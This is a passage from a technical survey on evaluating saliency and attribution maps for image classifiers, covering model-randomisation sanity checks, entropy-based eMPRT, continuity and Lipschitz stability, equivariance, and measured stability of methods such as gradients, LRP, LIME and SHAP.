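One way to detect a method that ignores the model is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the map changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests of this kind. The parameter-randomisation test replaces the weights of the top layer with random values, then those of the next layer, and so on to the bottom, and compares each new map with the original. The data-randomisation test trains a second copy of the network on shuffled labels. The copy reaches over 95% accuracy on its training images by memorising them, but does no better than chance on new ones. In both tests, the map should change substantially.

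When the image classifier Inception v3 was randomised in 17 steps, the input gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed. The guided backpropagation map did not change, and neither did the Guided Grad-CAM map, which is the guided backpropagation map multiplied by the Grad-CAM map. In the test with shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps of randomization, and the ranking of the absolute scores stayed similar. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply a gradient by pixel values (or by their difference from a baseline), so even a random gradient leaves a visible trace of the image. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a map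 for a legitimate one when the network was trained on random labels.

They also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, which involves no model. For some methods, including guided backpropagation, the two looked strikingly similar. Part of the reason is that neighbouring pixels in a uniform area activate the same units and so have the same gradient, while pixels along an edge have a different one. An edge map can easily pass for an explanation, because a reader who expects the classifier to use the bird in a photograph sees the bird's outline and takes it as confirmation. Edge maps should also do well on most measures of focus, because large parts of a typical photograph have no sharp edges.

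### Disputes over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the outcome depends on the task. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so even a good attribution method could mark the digit for both a random network and a trained one. They therefore designed tasks in which the network has to ignore part of the image. In one task, each image paired a photograph from one group of five classes with a photograph from another, and only the first photograph determined the correct label. A ResNet18 classifier reached about 77% accuracy, where guessing would give 20%.

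For a picture of an espresso next to a baboon, guided backpropagation and the input gradient both highlighted only the espresso, which determined the label. Both methods highlighted both photographs on a random network and on a ResNet18 that had not been trained on the pairs. Yona and Greenfeld only judged example maps by eye, but their results show that guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned.

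This result is compatible with the theory of image recovery. Training on the pairs can teach the filters to ignore baboons, so guided backpropagation leaves the baboon out of the image it recovers. It may still produce nearly the same map whichever class is chosen. Nie and colleagues found that the trained convolutional layers determine which image patches remain in the map, and that randomising the dense layers above them makes almost no difference.

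Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to the way the tests measure similarity. Many researchers use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares corresponding patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps. It is the product of two factors. One compares the average scores of the patches, and the other measures how closely their scores vary together:

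$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

Here $c$ is a small constant. If the two maps are independent noise, their covariance is about zero, and so is the SSIM. Low similarity counts as a good result in this test, so a method that returns random numbers without using the model gets an almost perfect score. Input gradients contain a lot of noise, which also raises their scores.

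Their other objection is that randomising from the top leaves much of the network intact. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the later layers are randomised. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose one set of channels has activations at least five times as large as those of another set of the same size. If the strong set's total contribution to a unit is positive, a theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that random weights give the weak set a larger contribution only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy a signal past a layer, randomising that layer may hardly change the output.

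These objections could explain why the randomisation test and tests of faithfulness disagree. Binder and colleagues ran a version of the deletion test on 1,000 images, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of each image with patches from a blurred copy. Guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than input gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. But blurring removes edges, which guided backpropagation tends to mark, so it may have done well only because the classifiers need edges. Including an edge detector in the comparison would help to settle this.

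More recent results show that the outcome of a randomisation test can depend heavily on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) tests SplitLRP by randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. The rank correlation between the old and new maps was about 1.00, and a comparison of local edge directions gave about 0.99, so by these measures the maps barely changed. But the SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56, which indicates a large change. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the first two measures but not SSIM, because of the objections by Binder and colleagues.

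Cosine similarity has the opposite weakness when maps vary little and have no negative scores. The maps $(10, 10, 10, 11)$ and $(11, 10, 10, 10)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.998, although their highest scores are at opposite ends. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a similar result for an image classifier with a built-in attribution map. After randomisation, the cosine similarity of its maps was still 0.963, but the overlap of the top 10% of patches was 0.109, compared with 0.10 expected by chance.

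Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map responds to the model's parameters at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. Sarpong and Commey also treat the test as necessary but not sufficient. A method could pass by highlighting the wrong features for a trained network and different wrong features for a random one.

### Comparing entropy before and after

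Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a version of the test that doesn't need a similarity measure. They reason that randomising every layer makes the network's output less informative, with the probability spread over more classes. A map that follows the network should then become less informative too, so its entropy should rise. Their score, the Efficient Model Parameter Randomisation Test (eMPRT), is the relative increase:

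$$\text{eMPRT} = \frac{H_{\text{random}} - H_{\text{trained}}}{H_{\text{trained}}}$$

Both terms are entropies of a histogram that sorts a map's scores into 100 bins. If the entropy rises from 2 to 3, the result is 0.5. A method that returns random numbers has about the same high entropy before and after, so its result is close to 0, whereas with SSIM its result is excellent. The test is also fast because it uses only two maps per image.

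Hedström and colleagues applied it to ten attribution methods, using VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on photographs and LeNet, a much smaller network, on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. No method was consistently the best. Guided backpropagation ranked above input gradients and SmoothGrad, which reverses the order that Adebayo and colleagues found. The maps from all ten methods changed to some degree when the network became random, so every method passed the yes-or-no form of the test. But none of the maps reached the entropy of random noise, and Hedström and colleagues concluded that all ten methods performed poorly in absolute terms. In some settings, LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below the random numbers.

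The order of randomisation explains part of the disagreement about guided backpropagation. Hedström and colleagues ran the original test in both directions on the two photograph classifiers. Randomising a single layer at either end reduced accuracy to about 0.001. Guided backpropagation maps barely changed when randomisation started at the top layer, but changed much more when it started at the bottom. The theory of image recovery predicts this, since the lower layers contain the filters that select the patches.

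They scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1, based on whether its results stay consistent after minor disturbances and change after severe ones. Across 16 combinations of network, data set and group of methods, eMPRT scored between 0.55 and 0.74 and the original test between 0.52 and 0.69. eMPRT did better in 12 of the 16, though often by less than the variation between repeated runs.

The formula also favours methods whose maps start with low entropy. With 100 bins, the entropy can't exceed $\ln 100 = 4.61$. A clean map that starts at 2 can therefore score up to 1.30, while a noisy map that starts at 4 can score at most 0.15, however strongly it depends on the network. This may partly explain why guided backpropagation ranks high.

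A more basic problem is that a random network does not always produce a disordered map. *Playing the network backward* describes a fully randomised ResNet-50 whose output no longer changed when two of the attribution methods varied regions of the image. Both methods therefore gave every region the same score, which is correct for that network. A constant map has a histogram entropy of 0, so eMPRT would give these methods −1, its lowest possible score.

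## Why should similar inputs receive similar explanations?

In their 2017 tutorial *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller state the continuity requirement that nearly equivalent data points should receive nearly equivalent explanations. The requirement applies only if the model's output also varies continuously with the input, because the explanation may need to change abruptly when the output does.

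To quantify violations, they look for the largest ratio of change in the map to change in the input:

$$\max_{x \neq x'} \frac{\lVert M(x) - M(x') \rVert_1}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

The numerator adds up the absolute differences between the scores, and the denominator is the ordinary straight-line distance between the inputs.

This ratio measures something stricter than continuity. An explanation function is continuous if the change in the map shrinks to zero whenever the change in the input does. A Lipschitz bound also limits the rate of change, by requiring some constant $L$ such that

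$$\lVert M(x) - M(x') \rVert \le L\, \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. The ratio above is the smallest $L$ that works.

A useful requirement has to limit how fast an explanation changes, which continuity alone doesn't do. If a pixel's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 while its brightness changes by a millionth, the explanation function is continuous, but no reader could tell the rise from a jump, and the Lipschitz constant $L$ has to be at least a million. On stored images, every explanation function counts as continuous, because each pixel has only 256 brightness levels and so no other image can be arbitrarily close. Continuity is still useful in proofs, because a method that can't be continuous can't satisfy a Lipschitz bound either. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) uses it in this way.

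### A map that jumps when the output does not

Montavon and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $f(x_1, x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ for two non-negative features. A small ReLU network can compute it with three hidden units:

$$a_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad a_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad a_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$$

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{a_1 + a_2 + a_3}{2}\right)$$

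The first two units add up to the absolute difference between the features, and the third gives their sum. Adding this difference to the sum and halving the result gives the larger feature. At $(0.6, 0.4)$ the units have the values 0.2, 0 and 1, so the output is 0.6.

Gradient times input gives the map $(0.6, 0)$ at this point, because only $x_1$ affects the output. At $(0.4, 0.6)$ it gives $(0, 0.6)$. The whole score switches from one feature to the other where the two are equal, even though the output is continuous there.

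A version of LRP that uses only positive contributions behaves differently. At $(0.6, 0.4)$ it first divides the output of 0.6 among the hidden units in proportion to their values, so $a_1$ receives 0.1 and $a_3$ receives 0.5. Only $x_1$ contributes positively to $a_1$, so it receives all 0.1. Both features contribute to $a_3$, so its 0.5 is split into 0.3 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$. The map is $(0.4, 0.2)$.

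| Input | Output | Gradient times input | LRP, positive contributions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | (0.4, 0.2) |
| (0.501, 0.499) | 0.501 | (0.501, 0) | (0.2515, 0.2495) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | no gradient at the tie | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (0.499, 0.501) | 0.501 | (0, 0.501) | (0.2495, 0.2515) |
| (0.4, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.4) |

When the input moves from $(0.501, 0.499)$ to $(0.499, 0.501)$, the gradient times input map changes about 250 times as much as the input, measured by straight-line distance. For LRP with positive contributions, the ratio is 1. (The tutorial's formula measures the map differently from the input, which makes both ratios 1.4 times larger.) The gradient times input ratio rises to about 2,500 for inputs ten times closer to the tie and has no upper limit, while the LRP ratio never exceeds 1.15.

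The maps depend on the choice of LRP rule. With a negligible $\epsilon$, the $\epsilon$ rule gives the same maps as gradient times input, because this network has no bias terms. It divides the 0.1 at $a_1$ into 0.3 for $x_1$ and −0.2 for $x_2$, and the −0.2 cancels what $x_2$ receives from $a_3$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ also gives these maps, since the line from the baseline to the input never crosses the tie. Integrated Gradients is continuous only under further conditions, such as a continuous model gradient, although Fokkema and colleagues describe it as always continuous.

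Neither map is simply wrong. Gradient times input correctly shows that a small change in $x_2$ has no effect at $(0.6, 0.4)$. But at $(0.501, 0.499)$ it gives $x_1$ the full score of 0.501, although setting $x_1$ to zero would lower the output by only 0.002, because $x_2$ would then be the larger feature.

The LRP map has some independent support. Suppose both features start at zero and we restore them one at a time. At $(0.6, 0.4)$, $x_1$ adds 0.6 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, an average of 0.4. Similarly, $x_2$ adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, an average of 0.2. These averages are the Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a joint payoff, and they equal the values in the LRP map.

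However, the match depends on how the network is built. The same function can be written as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. On this network, the same LRP rule gives $(0.2, 0.4)$ at $(0.6, 0.4)$, with the higher score on the smaller feature. This explanation function has no jump either, so we can't use continuity to decide which of the two LRP maps is better. Another reason for caution about the rule is that *When Explanations Lie* lists deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues used to get their continuous maps, among the methods that failed its sanity check.

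### Why people want continuity

People who study the map of one image usually hope to learn how the model treats similar images. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that people expect nearby data points to have similar important factors. If maps change erratically, a reader can't generalise from one to the next, so *ExSum* (2022) treats robustness as one aspect of whether people can understand a model.

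Continuity can also help expose faults in an attribution method. If the model processes two similar inputs in nearly the same way, a large difference between their maps has to come from the method. This is clearest when a method that uses random samples, such as SmoothGrad, gives different maps for the same image on two runs, because neither the model nor the image has changed.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find causally faithful ones. Two conflicting maps of the same computation can't both be complete, so requiring robustness can rule out some explanations. But a method can also be robust because it repeats the same mistake.

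The practical argument is that people act on explanations. If a bank refuses a loan, the applicant may use the explanation to decide what to change. According to Fokkema and colleagues, the usual reasoning in this setting is that similar users should get similar options. Suppose two applicants have almost identical finances, but one is advised to earn more and the other to pay off debts. If they compared advice, both would have reason to doubt it. An unstable method also makes manipulation easier. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) points out that an adversary can alter an input imperceptibly so that the user sees whatever explanation the adversary prefers.

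User trust is a weaker argument, because users could also come to trust a method that was consistently wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, mentions increased trust as a benefit of continuity.

### When the explanation should change abruptly

The main objection is that a model's behaviour can really change between two similar inputs. *ExSum* gives the example of a decision tree, a model that sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions. The first question is whether the second feature exceeds a threshold. Two inputs that differ only in that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, fall on opposite sides of the threshold and go down different branches, which may use entirely different features. A correct explanation has to reflect this, even if both branches give the same answer.

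A classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few labels, so many different calculations produce the same label. A matching predicted label is therefore weak evidence that the model processed both inputs in the same way. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) makes this point about attacks on attribution methods, which look for a slightly altered input with the same label but a different map. Requiring equal scores instead of equal labels would help, but equal scores can also come from different calculations. In the max example, the output is exactly 0.501 on both sides of the tie, but a different feature determines it on each side.

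*Why do explanations fail?* (2024) concludes that instability can be a fault or a desirable property, depending on its cause. If the model itself changes steeply, a faithful explanation will look unstable. Explanations that describe a smaller neighbourhood should also be less stable, because they average over less of the model's behaviour. The more interesting case, according to *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, is an explanation that is sensitive when the model is not.

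An explanation that hides a real jump can also deprive people of information they need to contest a decision. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) discusses a continuity rule for decisions rather than explanations, under which people with very similar features should receive the same decision. To find a violation, a person needs a counterfactual, which is a similar input that the model would have judged differently. If the rule applies to both inputs and they are close enough, the person has grounds to contest the decision.

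Similar inputs should not always receive similar explanations. In one of the paper's examples, two loan applicants are very similar, but one is 17 and the other is 18. If a lender refuses all minors, age explains the refusal of the younger applicant, while the decision about the older one may depend mostly on income. An attribution method that made the two explanations nearly equal would misrepresent at least one decision. If the law gave no reason for the difference, the method would also hide evidence that an applicant could use in a complaint.

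Fokkema and colleagues prove that continuity can conflict with useful advice. They require an attribution to point in a direction that would help the user, whenever such a direction exists. Suppose the model computes $x^2$, and a user wants to raise the output by at least 0.5 but can change $x$ by at most 1. Increasing $x$ by 1 raises the output by $2x + 1$, which is enough if $x \ge -0.25$. Decreasing $x$ by 1 is enough if $x \le 0.25$.

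Users below −0.25 therefore need a negative attribution, and those above 0.25 a positive one. A continuous attribution must be zero somewhere in between, and a user at that point gets no direction, although either direction would work. SmoothGrad, for example, gives $2x$, which is zero at $x = 0$.

The general theorem shows that, for each of many definitions of what users want, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both continuous and helpful in this sense. The problem does not arise if a user wants a particular class and the inputs in that class form a convex region, one without dents or holes, because the direction to the nearest such input then changes continuously.

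Fokkema and colleagues argue that ties between directions matter even if exact ties are rare, because every user near a tie has a close neighbour who gets very different advice. If a method had to sacrifice either useful advice or continuity, they would keep the useful advice. They suggest reporting all helpful directions instead of choosing one. At $x = 0$ the explanation would then list both directions, as it would for users slightly to either side. This makes continuity easier to achieve but makes the explanation longer.

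### A map that never changes

A method that returns the same map for every input, such as one that always marks the top left pixel, satisfies every Lipschitz bound. For almost any nonlinear model, a constant map contains no information about why two inputs received different outputs.

A constant map satisfies continuity, which limits how much maps may differ but never requires them to differ. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) adds the requirement that inputs with the same explanation should receive the same prediction. A constant map fails this requirement if the model predicts more than one class. Real-valued maps rarely repeat exactly, so the paper also discusses grouping similar maps or treating maps within a chosen distance as equal.

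Another test applies the explanation of one input to similar inputs. The review *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) describes this test for explanations that are themselves predictive models. The explanation of one input should accurately predict the original model's output for a slightly different input.

In the max example, the gradient at $(0.501, 0.499)$ gives the local rule $f = x_1$. On the other side of the tie, at $(0.499, 0.501)$, this rule predicts 0.499 and the true output is 0.501, an error of only 0.002. The gradient therefore predicts nearby outputs accurately where its map is least stable, but the jump in the map can still mislead a user who wants to know which feature to change.

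### Which inputs count as similar?

Any continuity requirement depends on a definition of similar inputs. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence lists several options in its catalogue of evaluation measures. Some researchers compare an input with everything within a fixed distance, and others with its nearest neighbours in the data. Some also require the inputs to have the same predicted label or similar logits, which are a network's raw class scores before they are converted into probabilities. Others generate neighbours by changing the input in ways that make sense in its domain.

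Distance alone can be misleading, because the model's prediction may change and change back between two close inputs. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) uses a stricter relation, in which two inputs are connected if a chain of small steps joins them and the predicted class stays the same at every step.

Pixel distance also differs from what people mean by similarity. A small rotation can change many pixels around the edges of an object without changing what the picture shows. *Beyond the Veil of Similarity* (Huang, Mezzi and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes semantic continuity, the requirement that inputs with similar meanings receive similar explanations. The paper's first definition takes a reference image and changes it gradually, for instance by rotating a triangle. The further the triangle rotates, the more the new map should differ from the original.

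This is a stronger requirement than continuity because the map must keep changing, so a constant map would fail. It can't hold for every kind of change, though. An equilateral triangle looks the same after a rotation of 120 degrees, so its map should return to its original form. Huang and colleagues therefore computed their correlations for rotation over only the first 30 degrees.

They also recognise that the definition conflicts with correctness if the model doesn't detect the change. In another experiment, they gradually added glasses to pictures of faces and used a classifier to detect whether the person wore glasses. In one series, the classifier never detected them. A map that changed steadily as the glasses appeared would have reflected the change in the picture rather than the model's output. Their revised definition therefore compares the change in the map with the model's confidence.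 If the model is more confident that one version of a face has glasses than another, the first version's map should be further from the original face's map.

The revision ties the requirement to the model, but confidence is a single number that can be the same for two inputs even if different features determine it, as with the two outputs of 0.501.

Shifted images need another kind of comparison. If the handwritten 3 moves two pixels to the right, its map should also move two pixels to the right. Comparing the two maps pixel by pixel would count this correct behaviour as instability. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, separate two properties. A model is invariant if a transformation $g$, such as a shift, leaves its output unchanged, $f(gx) = f(x)$. An explanation function is equivariant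 if the map undergoes the same transformation as the input, $M(gx) = gM(x)$. For an invariant model, they expect attribution maps to be equivariant, and they score this by averaging the cosine similarity of the two sides over the set $G$ of transformations:

$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \cos\big(M(gx),\, gM(x)\big)$$

A score of 1 means perfect equivariance.

The max function is invariant to swapping its two features, and the inputs $(0.501, 0.499)$ and $(0.499, 0.501)$ are swapped copies of each other. Their gradient-times-input maps, $(0.501, 0)$ and $(0, 0.501)$, are swapped copies too. The method therefore gets a perfect equivariance score on the same pair of inputs that gave a ratio of 250.

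Equivariance can also detect a fault that continuity misses. On the second network for the max function, LRP with positive contributions gives $(0.2, 0.4)$ at $(0.6, 0.4)$ but $(0, 0.6)$ at $(0.4, 0.6)$, so swapping the inputs does not swap the attributions. The cosine similarity between the two maps after one is swapped is 0.45. Averaging this with the similarity of 1 for the unchanged input gives a score of 0.72.

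According to Crabbé and van der Schaar, many attribution methods are guaranteed to be equivariant if the transformation only rearranges the features and leaves the baseline unchanged. A black baseline meets the second condition for shifts because it stays black when shifted, but a random baseline generally doesn't. In one of their examples, a model assigned exactly the same probability to a picture of a T-shirt and a transformed copy, but Gradient SHAP, which uses random baselines, produced clearly different maps for the two.

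Some other kinds of explanation should not change at all, such as a list of the concepts present in an image. Crabbé and van der Schaar show how to make these invariant by averaging the explanations of all transformed copies of the image. Attribution maps have to be shifted back before they are averaged. Otherwise, if the method is equivariant and the shifts wrap around the edges of the image, every score lands on every pixel once and the average is a constant map.

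Many networks are only approximately invariant, so there is much less reason to expect their attribution maps to be equivariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained a network on shifted copies of its images until its output was almost invariant to shifts, but its attribution maps were still far from equivariant. In another network, the output stayed almost invariant throughout training while the gradient lost its equivariance.

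A tiny ripple in a model's output can have a steep slope. Adding $0.001 \sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001, but changes its slope by up to 1 in either direction. A model can therefore have very different gradients at two nearby inputs even when its outputs are almost the same.

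## How stable are attribution maps when tested?

For most attribution methods, researchers have found pairs of images that look alike and get almost the same output from a network but receive very different maps. Random noise changes the maps less than alterations chosen to change them, and some methods are fairly stable when a photograph is brightened or slightly rotated. The results depend heavily on how researchers measure the change and which altered inputs they try.

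### Measuring the change in a map

The Lipschitz ratio of Montavon and colleagues covers every pair of inputs, however far apart. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, saw no reason to expect similar maps for very distant inputs, so they limited the ratio to a neighbourhood of radius $\epsilon$ around the input $x$:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \epsilon} \frac{\lVert M(x) - M(x') \rVert_2}{\lVert x - x' \rVert_2}$$

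This is an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. An estimate of 5 means that, for some nearby input, the map changes five times as much as the input does. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare methods. They don't set a threshold for stability, because what is reasonable depends on the purpose of the explanation. For categorical data, where small continuous changes make little sense, they take the maximum over real test examples within the radius.

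Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed max-sensitivity, which Sarpong and Commey list among the standard measures. It is the largest change in the map within a radius $r$, without dividing by the change in the input:

$$\mathrm{SENS}_{\max}(x, r) = \max_{\lVert x' - x \rVert \le r} \lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert$$

Max-sensitivity can't exceed the local Lipschitz constant times the radius, but near a jump in the attributions, the Lipschitz constant can grow sharply while max-sensitivity barely changes. For gradient times input on the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the local Lipschitz constant is about 500 at $(0.501, 0.499)$ and about 5,000 at $(0.5001, 0.4999)$, which is closer to the tie. With a radius of 0.1, max-sensitivity is 0.78 at both points. Yeh and colleagues prefer max-sensitivity partly because it stays finite as long as the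 scores do, whereas the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network's gradient may be unbounded.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, designed three measures for cases where the model itself treats two close inputs differently. Each compares the relative change in the map with the change in something else, and all three have the same numerator:

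$$\Delta_M = \left\lVert \frac{M(x) - M(x')}{M(x)} \right\rVert$$

The division is feature by feature, so a score that falls from 0.5 to 0.3 contributes a relative change of 0.4. Relative input stability (RIS) divides by the relative change in the input, relative representation stability (RRS) by the relative change in the activations $a$ of a hidden layer, and relative output stability (ROS) by the change in the logits $h$:

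$$\mathrm{RIS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_M}{\max\left(\left\lVert \frac{x - x'}{x} \right\rVert, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{RRS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_M}{\max\left(\left\lVert \frac{a(x) - a(x')}{a(x)} \right\rVert, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

$$\mathrm{ROS} = \max_{x'} \frac{\Delta_M}{\max\left(\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert, \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by values near zero. The metrics include only altered inputs that keep the original predicted label. Despite their names, higher values mean less stable maps.

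Other studies compare only the order of the scores. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the features identically and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They also used top-$k$ overlap, the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring features that stay among the top $k$ after the input changes.

### What happens when every score doubles

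Suppose an input changes from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(1.1, 1, 1)$ and its attribution map changes from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to $(0.3, 0.5, 0.2)$. The activations of a hidden layer change from $(2, 1)$ to $(2.1, 1)$, and the logits change by 0.2. The table shows each measure for this pair of inputs, first with these attribution scores and then with every score doubled.

| Measure | Original scores | Doubled scores |
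|---|---|---|
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Max-sensitivity | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Relative input stability | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Relative representation stability | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Relative output stability | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Rank correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top-1 overlap | 0 | 0 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1 | 1 |

Doubling the scores doubles the first two measures, even though the picture and the ranking stay the same. A method can therefore look less stable only because its scores are larger, as with the stability measures that Myana and colleagues compared with LINV. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola don't mention rescaling the maps before comparing methods, so scale may account for part of the differences they found. Yeh and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiments by first scaling every map to length 1.

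The relative measures don't have this weakness, but they give a lot of weight to features with tiny scores. If a pixel's score rises from 0.001 to 0.011, the relative change is 10, which is 25 times that of a pixel that falls from 0.5 to 0.3, even though the first change would be hard to notice in a heatmap. A focused map has many scores close to zero, so it could do badly on these measures even if its bright regions never moved. The formulas also divide by zero when a score, pixel value or activation is zero, as happens with black pixels and inactive ReLU units, so an implementation has to add a constant to handle these cases.

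Relative output stability has its own scale problem, because it divides the relative change in the maps by the absolute change in the logits. Doubling all of a network's logits doubles its gradient maps but doesn't change its predicted labels. The relative change in the maps stays the same while the change in the logits doubles, so the measure halves.

Rank-based measures depend on how many features they cover. In the table, the top-1 overlap is zero, but the top-2 overlap is complete. For images, both rank measures also compare maps pixel by pixel. If a map consists of a line one pixel wide and the line shifts by one pixel, the top-$k$ overlap can fall to zero even though the two maps look almost the same.

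### Why random changes miss the worst case

Most of these measures are defined as a maximum over a neighbourhood, which contains too many inputs to test exhaustively. Yeh and colleagues estimated the maximum from 50 random changes to each image, and Agarwal and colleagues also used 50 for each record. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation, a search that chooses each new input based on the results so far.

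The difference matters most when an input has many features. Ghorbani and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model, $g(w^T x)$, where $g$ is a curved function. If the input changes by a small amount $\delta$, every score in the gradient map changes by the same fraction,

$$\frac{g''(w^T x)}{g'(w^T x)}\, w^T \delta$$

so the effect depends on how well $\delta$ lines up with the weights.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values. Suppose all the weights have the same size, $w$ has length 1, and each value may change by at most $\epsilon$. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out, and $w^T \delta$ is typically about $\epsilon$ in size. The largest of 50 random attempts is about $2.5\epsilon$. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the changes add up to $388\epsilon$, about 155 times the largest of the 50 random attempts.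 For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, matching the signs is about 11 times as effective as the best of 50 random attempts.

In this simple model, all the values in the map grow or shrink together, so their ranking stays the same. In deeper networks, the features react differently, and the harmful directions can change the ranking.

A good score from random sampling therefore shows that typical noise is fairly harmless, but a different change of the same size could still do far more damage. Searches for the worst case can also miss it, so every published maximum is a lower bound on the true one.

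Random samples also tend to lie at nearly the same distance from the input. If each pixel of a digit changes by a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1, the straight-line distance is almost always close to 1.6, so samples rarely fall very near the input. This is another reason sampling can underestimate the Lipschitz constant, which may be largest for very small changes.

### Small changes that leave the prediction intact

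Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested seven methods. Four of them (the input gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP) use the network's gradients or activations. The other three need only the model's outputs. Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and records how the output changes. LIME runs the model on many random variations of an input, fits a simple linear model to the results, and uses the linear model's weights as the scores. SHAP estimates Shapley values, usually from a sample of feature combinations.

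They first added random noise to a handwritten digit. The classifier's probability for the predicted class hardly changed, but the maps varied considerably, and those of LIME and occlusion sometimes changed dramatically. They then searched for the worst change within a radius of 0.1, and it affected all the methods. A ResNet classifier gave a photograph of a bull mastiff a probability of 0.7308 and the altered copy 0.7307. People could hardly tell the two apart, but their input gradient maps looked remarkably different. This shows that such pairs exist. It doesn't show how common they are, because the search took too much computation to repeat on many photographs of this size.

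Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola concluded that LIME and SHAP, which probe a model from outside, were less stable than the gradient-based methods. They limited each search to 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP, instead of 200, because these methods take longer to compute. A shorter search should find fewer bad cases, so it can't explain why the two methods did worse.

LIME's randomness might help explain why its maps are unstable. If two runs on the same image differ by 0.1, the Lipschitz ratio for two images only 0.001 apart will be around 100, even if the model treats them identically. LIME also scores groups of neighbouring pixels as units, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola blame these coarse groups for much of its sensitivity. Like the randomness, the groups come from the method rather than the model.

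Another of their experiments shows that the model also affects stability. On a dataset with only two features, the LIME and SHAP maps were stable when they explained a linear classifier, but varied greatly within small neighbourhoods when they explained a small neural network. The methods were the same, so the difference must have something to do with the network's more complicated behaviour. Their tests on tabular data also don't separate the method's effect from the model's. Most of them used random forests, which combine many decision trees. The outputs of these models change in steps, so two close inputs can easily fall on different sides of a step.

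Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether a map should be stable when the model isn't. Suppose a classifier uses the object in each photograph along with bits of background noise that differ from one image to the next. A map for debugging the classifier should show the noise, but someone who wants to learn about the objects may prefer a map with only the features that the model uses consistently. For that second purpose, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola would require the explanation to be more stable than the model.

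Yeh and colleagues' results are easier to interpret because each map has length 1, so identical maps differ by 0 and unrelated ones by about 1.41. The table gives the largest difference between maps that 50 random changes to an image produced, averaged over 50 images. Each change altered each input value by at most 0.1. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs and ImageNet contains larger ones.

| Method | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
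|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.56 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 1.08 | 0.93 |
| Guided backpropagation times input | 0.58 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.93 | not reported |

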